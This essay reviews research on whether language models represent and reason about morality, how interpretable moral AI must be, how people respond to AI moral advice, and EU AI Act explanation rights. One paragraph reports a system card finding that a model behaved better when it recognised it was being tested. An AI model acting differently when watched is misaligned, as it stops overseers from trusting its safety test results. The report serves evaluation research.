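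Reblitz-Richardson looked for a representation of moral conflict in OLMo-2. He trained probes on 300 short dilemmas that set one moral foundation against another. In one, a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The directions for the two foundations in conflict accounted for about 12% of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for unrelated foundations. He concludes that the model represents moral tension rather than a settled judgement.

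The probes learned only to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences, so that conclusion still needs a comparison between dilemmas and moral cases with an obvious answer. The other 88% of the direction could reflect tension, topics such as hospitals and painkillers, or noise from having only 20 examples of each conflict.

### Categories borrowed from a theory

Labelling sentences with six moral foundations guarantees six directions, whatever the model represents. Reblitz-Richardson's six directions spanned five dimensions after he subtracted their average, the maximum possible, but he points out that six random directions do the same.

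Testing a prediction that the labels don't guarantee is more informative. In moral foundations theory, care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind groups together. The directions for these foundations did not divide this way at any layer. In 10 of 16 layers, care was grouped with sanctity.

The statistical test could not have confirmed the theory, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three. The p-value would have been 0.10 even if the predicted division had ranked first of the ten, and it never ranked higher than fourth.

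Other theories divide morality differently. Oliver Curry and colleagues list seven kinds of cooperation, while Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray trace diverse moral judgements to perceived harm. Researchers could label the same sentences according to each theory and compare how well the resulting directions predict and change a model's verdicts on new cases.

The choice of control also depends on whether moral judgement is separate from other kinds of evaluation, a question on which Liga and colleagues take no side. Comparing moral wrongs with breaches of convention makes sense if the two are separate domains, as the psychologist Elliot Turiel argued. In that case, heads that handle theft and rudeness alike suggest that something moral is missing. Haidt treats moral judgement as one use of a broader capacity for evaluation, so on his account one would expect roughly the same overlap in people.

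### Dilemmas the model has read before

Models are trained on text that includes the trolley problem and many discussions of it, so they may repeat a familiar verdict without reasoning about the case. Neurons that are active when this happens may be responding to the familiar story rather than to its moral content. This is a concern for the audit by Dasdan and colleagues, which relies largely on trolley problems.

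A researcher could pair the trolley problem with an unfamiliar case that has the same structure, for instance an engineer who can divert a flood from five farmhouses towards one. If switching off a feature changes the model's answer about the trolley but not about the flood, the feature probably has more to do with trolleys than with weighing lives.

### The roadmap for moral competence

Haas and co-authors published a roadmap in *Nature* in 2026 for testing whether language models are morally competent. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site that interviewed co-author Joshua May, the roadmap distinguishes moral performance (giving appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them because of morally relevant considerations). According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), tests that look only at answers face a "facsimile problem" because a model can imitate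 moral reasoning without any stable commitments.

The roadmap calls for questions that models have not seen and that make it hard to guess what the questioner wants to hear. One of its examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Testers should also repeat each question in different words and formats. In one study that the roadmap cites, models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

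Testers should then change both morally relevant and irrelevant details of the case. For example, lying to one's spouse is normally wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, and whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. Testers need both kinds of change because a model that condemns every lie will pass the weekday test but fail the party test, while a model that reacts to every detail may do the reverse.

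*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in eight models, irrelevant changes to a case altered how many moral considerations the models listed but not what the lists were about. This is good evidence of stability, though a model that lists the same considerations for every case of a given type would also look stable. Testing relevant changes would show whether the lists depend on the facts of each case.

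The last problem the roadmap raises is pluralism, since norms differ between cultures. It suggests that developing culturally specific tests may require an international effort. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related difficulty within a single model, which can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable standpoint of its own. A feature that drives the model's verdict under one prompt might therefore not affect it under another.

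The same tests can apply to activations. A signal that represents wrongful deception should weaken when the lie becomes one about a surprise party, but stay the same when a morally irrelevant detail changes, such as the day from Monday to Tuesday. Restoring the weakened signal to its earlier value should bring back the earlier verdict. Dasdan and colleagues propose a similar standard called "mechanistic alignment", which requires ethically relevant features to cause the answer as the framing varies.

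### Moral reasoning with ordinary parts

Dasdan and colleagues also argue that a model's moral reasoning can be spread across many parts, none of which looks ethical by itself. A judge deciding on a sentence, for example, uses memory, language and arithmetic, none of which is specific to ethics. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites brain-imaging studies in which different moral concerns activate overlapping regions, in patterns that researchers can still tell apart.

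On this view, the shared heads that Liga and colleagues found are evidence against calling those heads moral, but not against moral reasoning in language models. A general circuit for good and bad could be part of a sound moral judgement if it responded to the right facts, for instance that the surgeon is cutting the patient to save his life and that the patient agreed. A feature that responds to the word "morally" does not meet this standard, even if it works with many other parts.

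Some people mean more than this by moral competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that if the term requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it. May doubts that current models are competent even by the roadmap's less demanding definition, but he thinks future systems might be. The surgeon example would be a fair test by the roadmap's definition. The model's verdict and the signal behind it should change if the patient has refused the operation, but not if the surgeon uses a laser instead of a scalpel.

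## How much explanation is needed, and by whom

A hospital could not run tests like those in the surgeon example on every decision, and many decisions would not need them. Vijayaraghavan and Badea ask how little explanation an artificial moral agent can come with and still be safe to deploy. They call this the minimum level of interpretability and argue that it depends on how the agent is built, what it is for and how much it can do. In the journal version of their 2023 preprint, published online in July 2024, they describe the levels as minimal safety requirements.

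### The four levels

The levels run from the easiest agents to build to the hardest. The right-hand column applies them to a program that ranks emergency patients.

| Level | What people can find out |
|---|---|
| Black box | Which patients went in and what order came out |
| Post-hoc explanation | A separate method's account of why one patient came first |
| Algorithmic transparency | How the program learns, or formal limits on what it can do |
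| Decomposability | An intuitive, step-by-step account of each major decision |

Vijayaraghavan and Badea call the ranking loose, and its third level, algorithmic transparency, has two meanings. Lipton originally used the term to mean understanding the learning procedure, for example through a proof that training settles on a solution. Such a proof would not show whether the program neglects elderly patients. In their recommendations, Vijayaraghavan and Badea mostly use the term in a more useful sense, to mean rules or probabilistic limits on the agent's behaviour.

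They recommend top-down or hybrid agents over purely bottom-up ones. If an agent remains a black box, its explanations or sequences of decisions should at least be consistent across important groups. A single-purpose agent needs guarantees about its behaviour, and a general-purpose agent also needs explanations of its steps as it works. Very large models and multi-agent systems need especially strong guarantees. If several groups of people depend on an agent, each group needs explanations it can understand. Moral goals should stay separate from performance goals, as they do in constrained planning.

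In general, an agent with more power to affect the world needs more interpretability. For example, a program that somebody writes to put cheerful news stories at the top of her own reading list hardly needs explaining. If she sold it to millions of people, the same code would need to be more interpretable, because it could help divide them into groups that never read the same news.

Vijayaraghavan and Badea concede that their evidence is limited, and they cite no experiment that deployed similar agents with different levels of interpretability and compared the resulting harm. They also assume that every moral decision needs some form of interpretability, yet conclude that people can trust some agents without any in narrow, well-defined tasks. The rules are easier to judge when applied to particular systems.

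### A triage tool

The program for emergency patients has one purpose, so the minimum explanation needed is a guarantee about its behaviour. The hospital might require that a patient never moves down the list because his condition has worsened. If the program is a readable scoring formula, an engineer can confirm this without test cases by checking that every sign of severe illness adds points.

If the program is a neural network, the hospital will probably have to settle for a statistical guarantee. Suppose it wants to know how often the program puts a patient in mortal danger at the back of the queue. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no such failure in n independent test cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

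(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, the hospital needs about 3,000 dangerous cases without a failure. To show the same for a group that makes up 2% of these patients, it needs 3,000 cases from that group, or about 150,000 in all if it samples at random. Consistency across groups is therefore hard to show even for a narrow tool. The result holds only while future patients resemble those tested.

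Still, a hospital could meet this minimum by listing the facts the program uses, defining what counts as a failure and collecting cases.

### A general assistant

None of that is true of a language model that a doctor asks about breaching confidentiality. Nobody can list all the questions people will ask it, and competent judges disagree about what would count as a failure. Vijayaraghavan and Badea's rules require the highest level for such a model because it is large, general-purpose and open to many kinds of user. It is also built mostly bottom-up, which they advise against.

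They thought written reasoning could supply the step-by-step account. Their evidence included chain-of-thought prompting and MoralCoT, the method for judging exceptions to rules. Later faithfulness tests undermine this view, so written reasoning belongs nearer to the second level. Methods that work on activations don't supply that account either. Patching can show that an attention head contributed to a "yes", but no one has used it to fully explain a verdict on a case like the doctor's.

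Taken strictly, then, the rules imply that no current assistant should give moral advice. The principle about power allows a more lenient reading. An assistant that only advises has less power than one that acts, so a lower level of explanation might be enough, as long as people weigh the advice before following it. Several experiments have tested whether they do.

### Whether people weigh the reasons

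People rate the moral advice of language models highly. In a study published in 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, The Decoder's article on the preprint, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and equally nuanced. In a companion study, 501 American adults also preferred GPT-3.5's explanations of moral judgements to those of ordinary people, by small margins.

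GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which may account for part of its lead. A similar dispute followed *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), in which 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people without knowing which were which. The human answers came from undergraduates, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's advantage to style. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects more broadly that the average of many quick ratings is a poor measure of whether advice is good, because a rater who reads quickly may reject an answer that Appiah thought about for a long time.

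Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) partly met this objection in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* by including academics and clergy among their raters. To reduce differences in style, they gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. They also used dilemmas published after the model's release. Raters who did not know the source chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, and the result is compatible with an even split.

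In the main experiment, with 642 participants, people who saw only the dilemma favoured a human adviser in 72.6% of choices. Those who saw both pieces of advice favoured the human's in 53.2% of choices when the sources were labelled and 46.3% when they were not. The researchers conclude that seeing good advice reduces the aversion to AI. But the first group said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which text was more useful to the reader, and someone could prefer to ask a person while admitting that the machine wrote the better answer. Comparing the labelled and unlabelled groups avoids this problem because both answered the same question, and labelling reduced the share of choices favouring GPT-4 by about seven percentage points.

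None of these studies separates the advice from the reasons for it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) separates them in an experiment with 1,269 people, using a version of the trolley problem in which pushing a stranger off a bridge would save five others. Participants first read advice for or against pushing him. Some saw ChatGPT's argument and others only its recommendation, and the researchers attributed the text either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser. The table gives the percentage who then said pushing the stranger was right.

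| Advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, recommendation only | 77 | 23 |
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75 | 18 |
| Moral adviser, recommendation only | 78 | 19 |

The advice had a large effect, but the researchers detected no effect from the argument. Yet people who had followed ChatGPT rated its advice as more plausible when it came with an argument (4.31 against 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 6). An explanation can evidently make advice look better without affecting whether people take it. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people facing a hard dilemma welcome any way out, which might not apply to easier questions.

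Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested moral advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to a stranger for $300. In their first study, 189 people were equally persuaded by advice from "ChatGPT" and from a philosopher, although they considered the philosopher more reliable. In the second, 490 people first asked a chatbot for help with other problems, and half of them got ridiculous answers. For example, it recommended interpretive dance and potted plants to one person whose teammates were not doing their share. Participants noticed and rated the bad chatbot poorly, but its later advice about the dilemma influenced them about as much as the good chatbot's advice did.

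In the third study, with 663 people, the chatbot always recommended the selfish option but varied its reasons. It gave sensible reasons, absurd ones such as a prophecy by fortune-telling squirrels, or none, in which case it just restated the situation. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards selfishness on a 100-point scale, and adding sensible reasons persuaded them no further. Absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues infer that people defer to advice that looks good enough and check it only for obvious faults. They had not predicted the reversal, and they tested few dilemmas, so the size of these effects could differ elsewhere.

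If people read explanations mainly to look for faults, faithfulness matters a great deal, because they can't find an improper influence that the explanation leaves out. None of these experiments told participants whether the stated reasons had produced the recommendation, so they can't show how people would use a faithful explanation. The experiments do weaken the lenient reading of the rules, because an adviser whose recommendations people tend to adopt has more power than the title suggests.

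### The case for testing behaviour instead

A different response is to stop asking for explanations and test what the system does. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that patients benefit. Keswani and colleagues cite a version of this view by Korteling and co-authors, who hold that trust in AI should rest mainly on its objective performance. People's own accounts of their moral decisions are also unreliable, and hospitals employ surgeons despite psychologists' doubts about introspection.

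Testing can also find faults that explanations hide. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports on research in which language models showed a stronger bias than people towards doing nothing in moral dilemmas, as well as a systematic yes–no bias that people lacked. One of the researchers, Maier, warned that compelling answers are not necessarily sound. A user who reads a single well-argued "no" can't detect such a bias, but a tester can by rewording the question so that "yes" and "no" change places.

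The argument is strong for the triage tool, where the hospital can count deaths and delays. It is weaker for the doctor's dilemma. A drug trial has an agreed outcome, such as survival, but no agreed outcome would show whether the doctor should have kept the secret. Testers can check that irrelevant details don't change the verdict and that relevant ones do, but a system could pass both checks and still be consistently wrong. A good average also doesn't help someone whom the system has wronged. Vijayaraghavan and Badea report Rudin's complaint that black boxes let companies get away with faulty individual predictions as long as the average is good enough.

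Tests also assume that a system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports the model's safety tests, describes an attempt to check this assumption by examining the model's internal representations. The model often remarked during tests that the situation looked artificial. When researchers suppressed representations related to this suspicion, the model's misconduct increased in some cases. Some of its good behaviour may therefore have depended on recognising a test. Developers can use this method to judge how far to rely on test results, though it doesn't explain any single moral decision.

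### Who needs to know what

Vijayaraghavan and Badea divide the audience for explanations into developers and end users. This leaves out people who are affected by the system but don't use it. In the triage example, the nurse is the user, but the patient is the one who waits. In the doctor's dilemma, the former partner may be hurt by an answer she never sees.

Developers have the most to gain from ablation and patching, because they need to find the cause of a fault before they can repair it. They are also usually the only people with access to a commercial model's parameters.

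A nurse who has seconds to accept or overrule a ranking needs much less explanation. Seeing the two or three facts that put a patient first would help her, because she may know that one of them is wrong. Studies reviewed by Keswani and colleagues suggest that the right form of explanation depends on the profession. Physicians want explanations that refer to familiar evidence such as test results, and radiologists may want to see the relevant part of the image. According to one count in the same review, researchers have evaluated fewer than 1% of explanation methods for human understanding.

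Users may care most about whether the system relies on a factor they consider unacceptable. In research on military triage, medics were willing to delegate decisions to colleagues who would take somewhat more or less personal risk than they would. But medics who ignored group membership themselves were often unwilling to delegate to colleagues who favoured patients from their own group. An explanation for these medics could omit the exact weight of each factor, but it would have to show reliably which factors played no part, and a system's written reasoning is poor evidence of that.

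The patient who waited wants to know whether the program had her facts right and what she can do about the result. An accurate local explanation or counterfactual may be enough. She might learn that a mistyped temperature put her behind six other people, an error that is easier to dispute than the workings of a neural network. In the survey by Keswani and colleagues, more than half of the 150 respondents considered truthful explanations essential or very desirable in kidney allocation and in self-driving cars. More than half felt the same about being able to adjust the system's reasoning, which suggests that people want explanations partly so they can change something.

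An auditor has to find patterns that individuals cannot see from their own cases, such as the program ranking women with chest pain too low. Even a persuasive explanation of a single decision is therefore almost no use to her. She needs to submit thousands of controlled cases, compare errors between groups, as ProPublica did for recidivism scores, and know which version of the system produced each answer. To test claims about the model's internals, she would also need access to its activations or a developer willing to run her experiments.

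### What European law requires

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives some affected people a right to an explanation. The right applies when an organisation relies on the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. If she asks, the organisation must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

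The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, so the patient who waited could have such a claim. The hospital has the duty to explain, not the company that wrote the software. It would have to tell her, for instance, that the program ranked her seventh, mainly because of her recorded temperature, and that a nurse accepted the ranking. The article does not mention activations or specify how a hospital should establish the main elements of a decision when the program is a neural network. A court might accept a plausible post-hoc account that is not faithful to how the program ranked her.

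Most requests for moral advice fall outside the EU AI Act's right to an explanation. The Act does not count someone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes as a deployer, so a man who asks an assistant whether to forgive his brother has no deployer to demand an explanation from. General moral advice is also not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

An amendment known as the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. Those for stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, and those for systems built into products moved to 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. It is less clear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 already applies. It was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, and *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte,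 stresses that the Act's general date has not changed and that only individual obligations have moved. That suggests the right already applies, but it depends on the high-risk category, and most of the duties for that category do not yet bind anyone. A separate duty requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system in decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists this duty as in force with a grace period.

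The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt, another law firm. Providers whose generative systems were already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to label the content these systems produce, according to the consultancy EY. Article 50 also requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI system. This is the only duty in the Act that clearly covers an ordinary conversation about a moral problem, and it may not make users much more careful. Krügel and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from ChatGPT, and these participants followed it about as readily as those who thought it came from a moral adviser.
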